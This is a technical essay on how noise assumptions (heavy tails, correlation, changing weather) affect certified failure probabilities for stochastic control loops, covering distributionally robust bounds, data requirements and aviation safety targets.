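Defenders of a Bayesian plant model can reply that any model learned from limited data needs assumptions, and that a prior at least makes them explicit. An engineer can recompute the bound with several priors and inference methods and rely on the lowest result. This shows how sensitive the bound is to those choices, but it doesn't help if all the models are wrong in the same way.

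PAC-Bayes bounds offer another kind of guarantee. They limit the average error of predictions drawn from a posterior, with a stated probability over the random training data, and do not require the prior to be correct. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives such bounds for linear models and acknowledges that they may look conservative. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives a related bound for BNNs, which adds a term for the chance of drawing weights outside the set that its proof covers.

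These results bound the average prediction error on new data from the same source as the training data. A controller can steer the plant into regions where the training data were sparse and the model's errors are much larger than average. A bound on average prediction error therefore does not by itself bound the reach-avoid probability.

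## The same loop when the noise is heavy-tailed, correlated or changing

A wrong noise model can invalidate a certified probability even if the plant is known exactly. We can measure the effect in the one-dimensional loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), because its true failure probability is still easy to calculate when the noise changes.

### What each proof assumes

Most of the guarantees so far rely on some of these assumptions about the disturbance:

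- its distribution is known;
- it is independent of earlier disturbances;
- it does not depend on the state or the action;
- it has bounded size, or its components are independent of each other;
- its distribution does not change over time.

*A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019) states the second and third, and *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (2022) adds the fifth. The fourth comes from the computation, because Žikelić and colleagues need it to bound the expected value of their certificate by summing over intervals of noise.

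Some departures from the noise assumptions are harmless if the designer knows about them. If the noise depends on the state in a known way, the designer can include that dependence in the plant equation, as in the aircraft model, where the pilot's acceleration depends on the previous advisory. If the noise changes on a known schedule, a barrier can use a separate growth limit for each step, and the sum of these limits replaces cN in the bound. Unknown departures invalidate the proofs at different steps.

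| Method | What the proof uses | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate | The average of B after one step, given the past | B can grow by more than c |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | The same average, plus bounded or independent components for the check | The expected decrease can become an increase |
| Aircraft model with nine noise outcomes | The probability of each outcome, given the past | The recursion multiplies the wrong probabilities |
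| Interval Markov decision process with continuous noise | Limits on each transition probability, given the past | The true probability can lie outside the limits |
| Stochastic policy in a noise-free plant | Fresh, independent random draws by the controller | Any disturbance to the plant |
| Bayesian neural network as the plant | Weights and noise redrawn independently at each step | Weights that persist from step to step |
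| Worst-case set | A limit on the size of the disturbance | A single larger disturbance |

Independence over time is the assumption that physical disturbances most obviously violate. *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance* (2020) calls it "often unrealistic". *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that if the modelled region is bounded, unbounded noise is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the state never leaves it. The pendulum proof also made this assumption.

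### Student-t noise with the same variance

The Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but has much heavier tails. Far from zero, doubling a threshold makes a disturbance only about eight times less likely to exceed it. In this example, we scale the distribution so its standard deviation is still 0.1 and keep the disturbances independent.

A disturbance of size 1 or more now has probability 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ at each step, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻²³ under Gaussian noise. The probability that the loop fails within ten steps is about 0.4%, up from 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the Gaussian case.

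The typical failure also differs. With Gaussian noise, the most likely failure is a series of growing pushes in the same direction, about 0.19, 0.38 and 0.75 in the last three steps. With Student-t noise, it is a single large push, which a controller tuned to resist slow build-up may do little to counter.

The barrier x² still gives a valid bound of 0.1, because the mean and variance are unchanged. The bound from x⁴ is no longer valid, because the fourth moment of this distribution is infinite. The exponential barrier also has an infinite average after one step, so its bound of 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ is no longer valid either.

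The crude three-cell barrier does better than any of these. Its values never exceed 1, so its average always exists. With transition probabilities recalculated for the new noise, its ten-step bound rises from 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.0064, not far above the true value. The worst-case set with its tail gives 0.032, because a disturbance of size 0.5 or more now has probability 0.0032 at each of the ten steps. Unlike the calculation with x², both of these need the tail probabilities of the new distribution.

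Keeping the Gaussian certificate without checking the tail is dangerous. In *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2024) warn that a designer who naively assumes Gaussian noise may severely underestimate the probability of violating a constraint. Other methods relax the Gaussian assumption only slightly. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) assumes sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose tails shrink at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The paper calls this assumption mild because it covers Gaussian, uniform and all bounded zero-mean noise, but the assumption excludes Student-t noise.

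### One draw held for the whole run

If the noise is instead a single Gaussian draw repeated at every step, like a steady wind of unknown strength, the ten-step failure probability is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, as calculated earlier. The exponential barrier's bound therefore does not hold.

The bound of 0.1 from x² is still above the true value, but its proof no longer holds. After one step, the disturbance w is known from the past, so the next disturbance has mean w instead of 0.

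The bound itself can fail under another distribution. Let the held disturbance be 2/3 or −2/3 with a combined probability of 2.25%, and zero otherwise. Its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 0.01. When the disturbance is nonzero, the state's magnitude reaches 2/3 and then 1, so the loop fails within two steps with probability 2.25%, which exceeds the barrier's two-step bound of 2%.

We can fix this by treating the disturbance as a second state variable, which makes the process Markov again. Let B(x, w) be 1 if |x| ≥ 1 or |w| ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If B is 0, then |x| at the next step is below 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so B never increases. The average of B at the start is the probability that |w| ≥ 0.5, so the probability of failure over unlimited time is at most 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. This barrier depends on the disturbance even though the controller cannot observe it.

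### Gust models used in aviation

Real gusts fall between independent noise and held noise. The two standard models, Dryden and von Kármán, describe turbulence by its spectrum, which gives the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency. Madden's *Verifying Implementation of the Dryden Turbulence Model and MIL-F-8785 Gust Gradient* describes how a NASA flight simulator generates Dryden gusts by passing white noise through linear filters. The output stays correlated for about L/V, where L is the characteristic length of the turbulence and V is the aircraft's speed.

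With L = 1,750 ft and V = 300 ft/s, this time is 5.8 seconds. For the Dryden gust along the flight path, values 0.05 seconds apart have a correlation of 0.991. If the noise in the one-dimensional loop has this correlation and the same variance, the long-run standard deviation of the state rises from 0.1155 to 0.199. The limit of 1 is then 5.0 standard deviations away instead of 8.7. The probability that the state is outside this limit at a given step rises from below 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, almost as if the disturbance were held constant.

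Adding the gust to the state works here too, but it takes five extra variables, one for the along-path gust and two each for the sideways and vertical gusts. With 21 cells per variable, they would multiply the number of grid cells by about four million. Many engineers consider the von Kármán spectrum more realistic, but a finite set of linear filters can only approximate it, so a proof would also have to account for the approximation error.

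The gusts also change as an aircraft descends. Near the ground, the model sets the vertical gust's characteristic length equal to the height, so the correlation time shrinks on approach. Madden changed the simulator's filters because the old ones held constant a factor that varies with speed and length. MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Discrete)* lists influences that the model omits, including terrain roughness, wind shear and the magnitude of the mean wind.

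### Measured wind

These models are usually run with Gaussian white noise, which makes the gusts Gaussian. Measured changes in wind speed, however, have fat tails, according to *Small and Large Scale Fluctuations in Atmospheric Wind Speeds*.

*On the statistics of wind gusts* examined 275 hours of wind recorded four times a second near Germany's North Sea coast. A rise of 5.6 m/s within four seconds, or seven standard deviations, was about a million times as likely as under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, which is roughly the ratio between five times a day and once in 500 years. The wind stayed correlated for about 34 seconds, and the waiting times between gusts followed a power law, so gusts came in bursts separated by long gaps.

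Sim, Maass and Roman (2024), in *Distributions and correlation properties of offshore wind speeds and wind speed increments*, found similar tails in 20 months of one-second wind speed readings from a North Sea platform. On a logarithmic scale, the distribution of short-term changes looks like a tent, with tails that fall roughly exponentially or more slowly, whereas a Gaussian's fall much faster. All the moments of such a distribution are finite, so polynomial barriers would still work, but the barrier exp(30(x² − 1)) would have an infinite average. The force of wind on a vehicle also depends on the vehicle's shape and speed, so these data do not directly give the distribution of w.

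Part of the heavy tail comes from changing weather. When *On the statistics of wind gusts* considered only periods with similar mean wind speeds, the distribution of wind speed changes over longer intervals was much closer to Gaussian. *Statistical analysis of wind speed fluctuation and increments* (2008) found that fluctuations around a given mean speed are approximately Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to that speed. Pooling calm and windy periods therefore produces heavier tails than either has alone.

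In the one-dimensional loop, suppose the noise is Gaussian and independent within each day, with standard deviation 0.05 on calm days and 0.2 on windy days, and that one day in five is windy. The average variance is again 0.01. A ten-step run fails with probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ on a windy day and almost never on a calm one, so the average failure probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The bound of 0.1 from x² is valid for a run on a randomly chosen day because the bound is proportional to the variance. For a run known to take place on a windy day, the valid bound is 0.4.

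All the distributions in the table have mean 0 and overall variance 0.01, and the loop starts at 0 and runs for ten steps.

| Noise | True failure probability | Bound from x² | Exponential barrier | Worst-case set plus tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.1 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Independent Student-t | 0.004 | 0.1 | None | 0.032 |
| One held Gaussian draw | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | Not proved | False | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
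| Calm and windy days | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 on average | None | 0.025 on average |

### What a finite record can establish

An engineer who has recorded n independent disturbances can bound the probability of a larger one without assuming the shape of the tail. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) proves that the probability of exceeding the largest of n recorded disturbances follows the same law for every continuous distribution. The chance that this probability is greater than a/n is (1 − a/n)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵃ. Taking a = 3, the engineer can be 95% confident that a new disturbance will exceed the largest recorded one with probability at most about 3/n.

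The worst-case set with its tail required a disturbance of size 0.5 or more to have probability at most 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. To support that with 95% confidence, the engineer would need about 5.2 million independent readings, all below 0.5. If the disturbances came from wind that gives roughly one independent reading every 34 seconds, collecting them would take more than five years, and the wind's distribution would have to stay the same throughout.

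The limit of 3/n does not show how much smaller the tail probability might be. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no method can estimate the probability beyond the largest reading to within a given relative error for every distribution. A closer estimate requires assumptions about the shape of the tail. Even then, heavy tails require more data than light ones for the same target probability, according to *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024). A good fit to most of the data is weak support for such assumptions. Sim and colleagues had about 50 million readings at each height, and their fitted curve still underestimated how often winds exceed about 18 m/s.

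Rare jolts can cause problems for certificates. Suppose the loop's noise is Gaussian, except that one step in 100,000 has a jolt of size 2. A record of 10,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no jolts, yet the loop fails within ten steps with probability 10⁻⁴. The variance rises only from 0.01 to 0.01004, so the bound from x² barely changes. If the jolt had size 100, the variance would be 0.11 and the bound would exceed 1. Even a variance is therefore an assumption unless something limits the size of the disturbance. Capping the barrier at 1 fixes this, because a jolt of any size then adds at most its probability to the expected growth.

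Satellite navigation has the same problem with its sensor errors. Aviation systems use an overbound, a simple distribution chosen to assign at least as much probability to large errors as the real one does. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,562 range errors collected in one hour in Hong Kong. A Gaussian fitted the data well between about −1.5 m and 2 m, but not in the tails beyond.

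They then calculated protection levels, which are limits that the position error should exceed with probability at most 10⁻⁹. Even if all 4,562 readings were independent, the record alone could only show that the probability of an error larger than any recorded is below about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. The step from there to 10⁻⁹ depends on assuming that the far tail is Gaussian. Their overbound gave vertical protection levels 48% lower on average than those from an established Gaussian method. Both sets of limits exceeded every vertical error in the record, so the data could not show which was right at 10⁻⁹.

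A tail measured on one device may not apply to another of the same kind. In *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), range errors from 2020 to 2022 had heavy tails on both sides for some GPS and Galileo satellites and on one side for others, and were close to Gaussian for the rest.

### Keeping part of a certificate after a local change

A change in the disturbance or the plant does not always require a new certificate. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) considers a change confined to a known part of the state space, such as a water spill in one room of a warehouse. The behaviour inside that region may change in any way, but outside it the plant and the noise must stay the same, and the disturbances must still be bounded and drawn independently at each step.

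The method starts from a reach-avoid supermartingale C that proves a success probability ρ. It treats every entry into the changed region as a failure. If C is at least m throughout that region, the maximal inequality limits the probability of entering it before the target to 1/m. The certificate therefore still proves a success probability of

min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

If m is below 1, the certificate proves nothing. Lutz and colleagues show that when m is the greatest lower bound of C over the region, the same certificate cannot guarantee a higher probability for every possible change. In practice, interval bound propagation gives a safe value of m.

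In their example, a robot moves between two rooms with a certified success probability of 0.88. After another room becomes unreliable, the same certificate still proves 0.70, which corresponds to m of about 3.3. The bound can fall even if the robot's route avoids the changed room, because the certificate's value there is lower than the original proof would now require.

The same argument applies to the one-dimensional loop with Gaussian noise. Suppose anything may happen once |x| reaches 0.8. The exponential barrier is at least 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ there, and dividing its ten-step bound by this value gives a new failure bound of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. With x² as the barrier, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.16.

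Lutz and colleagues tested the method on nine navigation tasks, each with a change in one of seven rooms. It needed about a thousandth of the computing time of full recertification, which averaged 15 minutes. Two of the nine original certificates were low only in the start and target rooms. For these, the method kept an average probability of 0.65, while training a new certificate from scratch gave 0.53. Certificates that were low in other rooms lost more probability, because training had not favored high values in places that were safe at the time.

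A robot with several certified routes can also switch to another one. For a journey across the whole warehouse, the method recalculated the guarantee for each stage and picked the best remaining route. The average guarantee was 0.38, compared with 0.42 for retraining from the old certificates and 0.20 for retraining from scratch. When the changed room was next to the destination, the average for switching routes fell to 0.24, compared with 0.40 for retraining from the old certificates.

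This approach can handle stronger gusts in one corridor, whatever their distribution. If the wind gets stronger everywhere, the changed region includes the starting states, where C is at most 1, and the certificate no longer guarantees anything.

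## Guarantees that hold for a whole set of noise distributions

A designer who doubts the noise model can name a set of distributions that the real noise might follow and prove a bound that holds for all of them. Control theorists call the bound distributionally robust and the set an ambiguity set. If the set contains a single distribution, the bound is an ordinary certified probability. If it contains every distribution on a bounded range of disturbances, the bound is a worst-case guarantee, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the most harmful disturbance.

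### A game against an opponent who sets the odds

The proof treats the loop as a game. At each step, an opponent sees the state and the controller's action and picks a distribution μ from the ambiguity set D. The disturbance is then drawn at random from μ.

The backward recursion for the reach-avoid probability changes in only one place. V_k is still 1 on the target set and 0 on the unsafe set. Everywhere else,

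V_k(x) = min_{μ ∈ D} E_{w ~ μ}[V_{k+1}(f(x, π(x), w))]

In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a version in which the controller isn't fixed in advance, so the right-hand side also has a maximum over actions. They assume a continuous plant, closed safe and target sets, and bounded disturbances. Under these assumptions an optimal controller exists, although the opponent may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the minimum.

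In this recursion the opponent can choose a new distribution at every step, which can raise the worst-case failure probability. Suppose a token starts at 0, moves one place left or right at each step, and fails if it reaches −2 or 2. The opponent can set the probability of moving right anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the opponent must use the same value for the first two steps, the token fails within those steps with probability at most 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the opponent can change the value after seeing the first move, it can give a second move in the same direction a probability of 0.6, which raises the failure probability to 0.6.

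A bound against the stronger opponent covers noise that changes over time, and noise that depends on the past as long as its distribution given the past stays in D. For noise with a fixed but unknown distribution, the bound remains valid but may be loose. Chen and colleagues accept this looseness because a fixed opponent must use the same distribution at every step, so the problem no longer splits into one small problem per step.

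### Sets with a given mean and covariance

The simplest ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance. For the one-dimensional loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), let the set contain all noise distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. By Chebyshev's inequality, a disturbance of size 1 or more has probability at most 0.1² = 1%. The opponent can reach this bound by choosing a distribution in which the noise is 1 or −1 with probability 0.5% each and 0 otherwise.

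If the opponent repeats this choice at every step, a loop started at 0 stays there until the first jolt, which makes it fail. The probability of failure within ten steps is therefore 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The sharper form of the barrier x² gave the same value as an upper bound, so that bound is exact for this set of distributions. It is very loose for Gaussian noise, but no method that uses only the mean and variance of the noise can give a tighter one.

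*Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (Loureiro and Cunis, 2026) computes similar bounds for deterministic systems with a random starting state. The method searches for a function of state and time that is non-negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set, and never increases along a trajectory, so its starting value is at least 1 for every trajectory that enters the unsafe set. If a polynomial lies above this function at the starting time, the known moments determine the polynomial's average, which is an upper bound on the failure probability.

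In Loureiro and Cunis's one-dimensional example, the state follows dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x²) for one unit of time. Its initial value lies between −0.5 and 0.5, with mean 0 and mean square 0.05, and reaching 0.5 counts as failure. The computed bound on the failure probability is about 0.31. A hand calculation confirms this. The state reaches 0.5 in time only if it starts at about 0.33 or higher, and a distribution with probability 0.314 at 0.33 and the rest at −0.15 has the required moments. When Loureiro and Cunis simulated one smooth distribution with the same moments, the failure probability was only 0.079.

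### Wasserstein balls

Distributions with the same mean and covariance can have very different shapes. A Wasserstein ball instead contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance θ of a nominal one, such as a fitted Gaussian or a set of recorded disturbances. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The order-p version replaces the average distance with the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance.

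Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 as the nominal distribution and a Wasserstein ball of order 1 with radius 0.01. The opponent chooses a distribution in this ball to maximize the probability that |w| is at least 1. Moving 1% of the probability from 0 to 1 would use the whole budget, since 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Moving the disturbances that are already largest is slightly more effective. Those with |w| above 0.246 have probability 0.0139 and lie 0.72 from ±1 on average, so moving them to ±1 uses 0.0139 × 0.72 = 0.01. A disturbance of size 1 or more therefore has probability up to about 1.4% in one step, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻²³ under the Gaussian.

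### Turning the opponent's choice into a price

The minimum over all distributions in a ball looks impossible to compute, because there are infinitely many of them. Duality replaces it with a search over a single number. If the nominal distribution gives probability p_i to each of finitely many disturbances ŵ_i, and g(w) is the value V_{k+1} of the next state, then for a ball of order 1

min_{μ ∈ D} E_μ[g(w)] = max_{λ ≥ 0} { −λθ + Σ_i p_i min_w [g(w) + λ|w − ŵ_i|] }

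The number λ is a penalty per unit of distance. It replaces the limit on distance, so the opponent decides separately for each ŵ_i whether the gain from moving it exceeds the penalty. For order p, the formula uses θ and the distance raised to the power p.

Any multiplier λ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. For a distribution in the ball, the average movement penalty is at most λθ. Adding the penalty and subtracting λθ therefore cannot raise the average of g, and minimizing over w for each ŵ_i can only lower it further.

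The formula also gives a second check on the 1.4%, with the signs reversed because this is an upper bound on failure. With a penalty of 1.326 per unit distance, moving w to ±1 gains 1 and incurs a penalty of 1.326(1 − |w|), so the move is worthwhile only if |w| is above 0.246. The formula then gives 0.0139 again. A penalty of 2 per unit distance gives 0.02, a looser but still valid bound.

Chen and colleagues solve the dual problem numerically at each state, testing disturbances on a finite grid that the solver refines as it runs. The grid can miss the most harmful disturbance, so the computed success probability may be slightly too high unless a separate check bounds the error. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the numbers of state and disturbance variables.

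### What happens over ten steps

An opponent who can choose a new noise distribution at every step can make the same change each time. When the state is away from 0, the limit is closer and a smaller change is enough, so the probability of failure at each step is at least 1.39%. Over ten steps, the probability of failure is at least 13%.

A barrier function B gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If B changes by at most L per unit of disturbance, moving probability an average distance of θ raises the expected value of B by at most Lθ. Let B be 0 up to |x| = 0.35 and then rise linearly through 1 at |x| = 1, so L is about 1.54. Under Gaussian noise, B grows by at most 0.0025 per step on average, and the opponent can add at most 0.0154 per step by changing the noise distribution. The ten-step failure probability is therefore at most 18%.

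The same rule applies to neural certificates, and it allows only a small radius when the certificate is steep. In the earlier example, the reach-avoid supermartingale for a success probability of 0.999999 needed a Lipschitz constant of at least 999,999. Its value can't fall by more than 1 from a starting state, so if the noise adds directly to the state, the rule allows a radius of at most about one millionth.

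The guarantees also depend on the order of the ball. With order 2 and the same radius, 0.01, long moves are penalized more heavily, so |w| reaches 1 with probability at most 0.027% per step. The barrier x² also remains usable because the root mean square of the noise is at most 0.11, which raises the ten-step bound only from 0.1 to 0.121. With order 1, x² has no finite bound, since the ball includes distributions that place a tiny probability extremely far out.

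Pilipovsky and Tsiotras put the ball around the distribution of the whole noise sequence, so the disturbances need not be independent, and a single radius limits the opponent over the entire run. In the one-dimensional loop, an order-1 ball of radius 0.01 around the ten-step sequence allows a failure probability of roughly 2%. A per-step ball of that radius doesn't cover a disturbance drawn once from the Gaussian and held for the whole run, because its value is known after the first step, and a distribution concentrated at a single point is at least 0.08 away from the nominal Gaussian.

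### Claims of one in a million

The 1.4% is about 14,000 times one in a million. The next table shows how small the order-1 radius must be for a much lower probability. The last column gives the number of independent Gaussian readings needed for the average distance between the recorded and true distributions to fall to that radius.

| Radius | Highest probability that \|w\| ≥ 1 in one step | Readings needed |
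|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4% | About 170 |
| 0.001 | 0.15% | About 17,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.017% | About 1.7 million |
| 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001% (one in a million) | About 70 billion |

Counting needs far fewer samples if only one event matters. By the 3/n limit from the previous section, if three million independent readings are all below 1, the probability of a reading of 1 or more is at most one in a million, with 95% confidence. The ball needs many more samples because it has to control the whole distribution. Its radius must allow for sampling errors near the centre, and the opponent can use that allowance to move probability into the tail.

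Guaranteeing a failure probability of one in a million therefore takes more than an ambiguity ball of realistic size. The most effective addition is a physical limit on the disturbance, since this loop never fails if |w| stays below 0.5. Without such a limit, the designer must assume a shape for the tail of the noise distribution, which ambiguity sets were meant to avoid.

### Controllers built from a few samples

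At lower probabilities, robustness can help considerably. Chen and colleagues tested a heater that can only be on or off and must bring a room from between 23.6 and 23.8 degrees to between 24.4 and 24.6 within 12 steps, with a probability of at least 0.9. The true noise was uniform between −0.12 and 0.12, but the design method used only a few samples. They compared their controller with one designed as if the samples were the exact distribution, and repeated each setting 100 times. The table gives the true reach-avoid probability from the worst starting temperature, averaged over the repeats, and the share of repeats in which it exceeded 0.9.

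| Samples | Radius | Robust: average | Robust: above 0.9 | Samples taken as exact: average | Samples taken as exact: above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 95.7% | 99% | 66.2% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95.8% | 100% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 95.7% | 99% | 88.8% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 95.8% | 100% | 89.5% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 95.8% | 100% | 93.0% | 86% |

Chen and colleagues list ten of the runs that used five samples. In the three worst, the samples averaged 0.037 to 0.047 degrees too warm, and the success probability fell to between 0.35 and 0.56, presumably because the controller relied on warming that did not occur.

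An energy-saving rule may have widened the gap. Both controllers left the heater off whenever this kept the calculated success probability at 0.9 or more, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. In general, this rule does not preserve the 0.9 guarantee, although the paper claims it does. A controller could accept a 10% risk of failure at one step and another 10% at the next, which leaves a success probability of 0.81. Only the robust controller has some safety margin to absorb such losses.

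When the system only has to stay safe, with no target to reach, Chen and colleagues also use barrier certificates whose growth condition holds for every distribution in the ball. With five samples, they certified a safety probability of 0.9 over 40 steps for a one-dimensional system. In simulation, the controller designed with a ball of radius 0.1 stayed safe in 99.3% of runs, and the one designed with radius 0.01 in 91.8%. For a system with four state variables, they certified a safety probability of 0.92 over 100 steps, and 98.1% of simulated runs stayed safe.

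### Conditional value-at-risk and a neural controller

Some methods bound the average severity of the worst outcomes instead of the probability of failure. Let L be a loss that is positive when the system violates a constraint. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level ε is the average of L over the worst share ε of outcomes:

CVaR_ε(L) = min_β { β + E[max(L − β, 0)]/ε }

If the CVaR is zero or less, L is positive with probability at most ε. If that probability were higher, the worst ε fraction of outcomes would all be violations, and their average loss, which is the CVaR, would be positive. The converse doesn't hold, because even rare violations can make the CVaR positive if the losses are large enough. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras use CVaR because it is convex, whereas a direct limit on the probability of violation generally isn't.

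*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) bounds the worst-case conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a neural network's loss when the mean and covariance of its input are known. The output y of a ReLU neuron with input z satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. A semidefinite program combines these relations for all neurons to find a quadratic function of the network's input that is never smaller than the loss at the output. A second, smaller program then finds the highest CVaR of that function over all input distributions with the given mean and covariance. Because the loss never exceeds the quadratic function, this value is an upper bound on the loss's CVaR for all of those distributions.

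The closed-loop test used a linear plant with two state variables and a controller with three hidden neurons. The current state was random, with standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate, and the plant had no noise. Kishida computed an ellipse that bounds the next state, so the result covers one step. In this test the method gave the same ellipses as an earlier one based on Chebyshev's inequality. Unlike the earlier method, it also accepts other shapes, such as polygons.

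Relying on only two moments makes these ellipses larger. With n state variables, the input region extends √(n/ε) standard deviations from the mean. For n = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 4.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 for a Gaussian at the same probability. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the distances are 1,414 and 5.3 standard deviations.

The other methods in this section do not analyse a neural controller. Loureiro and Cunis use no controller, Chen and colleagues compute their own, and Pilipovsky and Tsiotras use linear feedback with a constant offset. *Nonlinear Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimal Control* (Zhong and Zhu, 2023) chooses actions by solving a new optimisation problem at every step. Its constraints limit only the expected state, and its algorithm ignores the error from approximating the plant as linear, so it doesn't certify a failure probability.

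The robust recursion itself would work with a neural controller if a program bounded the network's output over each cell and then applied the dual formula to the lowest value of V that each disturbance might lead to.

### Probability intervals estimated from samples

The bounds on transition probabilities in an interval Markov decision process also define an ambiguity set, and they can be estimated from data. If the plant is known and the noise is additive, we can add each recorded disturbance to the predicted next state and count how many results land in each cell. If 20 of 1,000 independent disturbances lead to a given cell, the exact 95% binomial confidence interval for that transition probability is 1.2% to 3.1%.

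All the intervals have to be correct at the same time. At an overall confidence of 95%, if none of the 1,000 readings lands in a cell, the upper limit on that cell's probability is about 0.3% for a single interval. A union bound over 14.9 million intervals raises it to about 1.9%. The final guarantee contains two probabilities, for example a 90% chance of success over the noise, with 95% confidence over the sample.

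*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build such models. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) built them for linear plants with known dynamics and noise of unknown, possibly non-Gaussian distribution. Nazeri and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to nonlinear plants with unknown dynamics but a known Lipschitz constant.

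Bahmani and colleagues took drone and space-shuttle models from the 2023 tool and computed controllers for tasks such as repeatedly returning to a target. The drone models had up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions, and the shuttle models had up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions. The opponent in their setting may use the entire history of the run. The controllers assign actions to the states of a finite model, and none is a neural network.

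Over unlimited time, reducing a lower limit to zero can change the guaranteed probability of success from 1 to 0. Suppose a drone keeps trying to land. If each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the drone eventually lands with probability 1. If the interval is 0 to 0.1, the opponent can choose 0 every time, and the drone never lands. The faster algorithms of Bahmani and colleagues require every possible transition to have a lower limit above zero. They argue that models learned from data meet this requirement naturally, because every observed transition has positive probability. But any transition missing from the data must then have an upper limit of exactly zero, which a finite sample can't prove.

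### How to choose the radius

The statistical way to set a Wasserstein radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence for the available number of samples. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras describe this procedure, but they centre their own ball on a Gaussian and treat the radius as given.

Chen and colleagues set their radii by hand. In the heater test, the average distance between 40 samples and the true uniform distribution is about 0.012, more than twice the radius of 0.005, so the true distribution usually lay outside the ball, where the theorem doesn't apply. In the one-dimensional barrier test, the theorem never applied, because no five equally weighted points can come within 0.1 of the noise distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a correct ambiguity set. The high success rates are evidence that the controllers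 work, but not that the certified probabilities hold for the true noise.

One can fairly object that a radius set by hand is arbitrary and makes the certified probability arbitrary too. A designer can partly answer this objection by reporting the largest radius at which the required probability still holds. An engineer can then judge whether the real noise might differ from the model by that much.

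That judgement is difficult because one radius covers very different errors. In the one-dimensional loop, an order-1 radius of 0.01 allows a constant bias of 0.01, or a rise in the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.1125. Either change leaves the ten-step failure probability below 10⁻¹². The same radius also allows a jolt of size 1 in 1.4% of steps, which raises the failure probability to at least 13%. If an engineer chose the radius to cover calibration errors, the resulting bound would depend almost entirely on the jolts.

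## Reading a certified failure probability against engineering safety targets

The certified failure bounds in the earlier cases range from about 6% per encounter for two aircraft to one in a million per run for learned controllers on small benchmark tasks. The acceptable failure probability depends on the application, and engineers usually state the requirement as a rate per hour.

### What one in a billion per hour covers

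The best-known target comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any failure condition that would kill several people on a large aircraft to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, though a calculated result up to three times higher may still qualify. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same limit, according to the training firm Sassofia (2024).

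The target applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it by dividing a goal of at most one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours among about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has similar hourly bands. They limit dangerous failures of safety functions that work continuously or have to act often.

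| Scheme | Class | Permitted rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Major failure condition | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| FAA | Hazardous failure condition | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| FAA | Catastrophic failure condition | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| IEC 61508 | Safety integrity level 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| IEC 61508 | Safety integrity level 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508 | Safety integrity level 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
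| IEC 61508 | Safety integrity level 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

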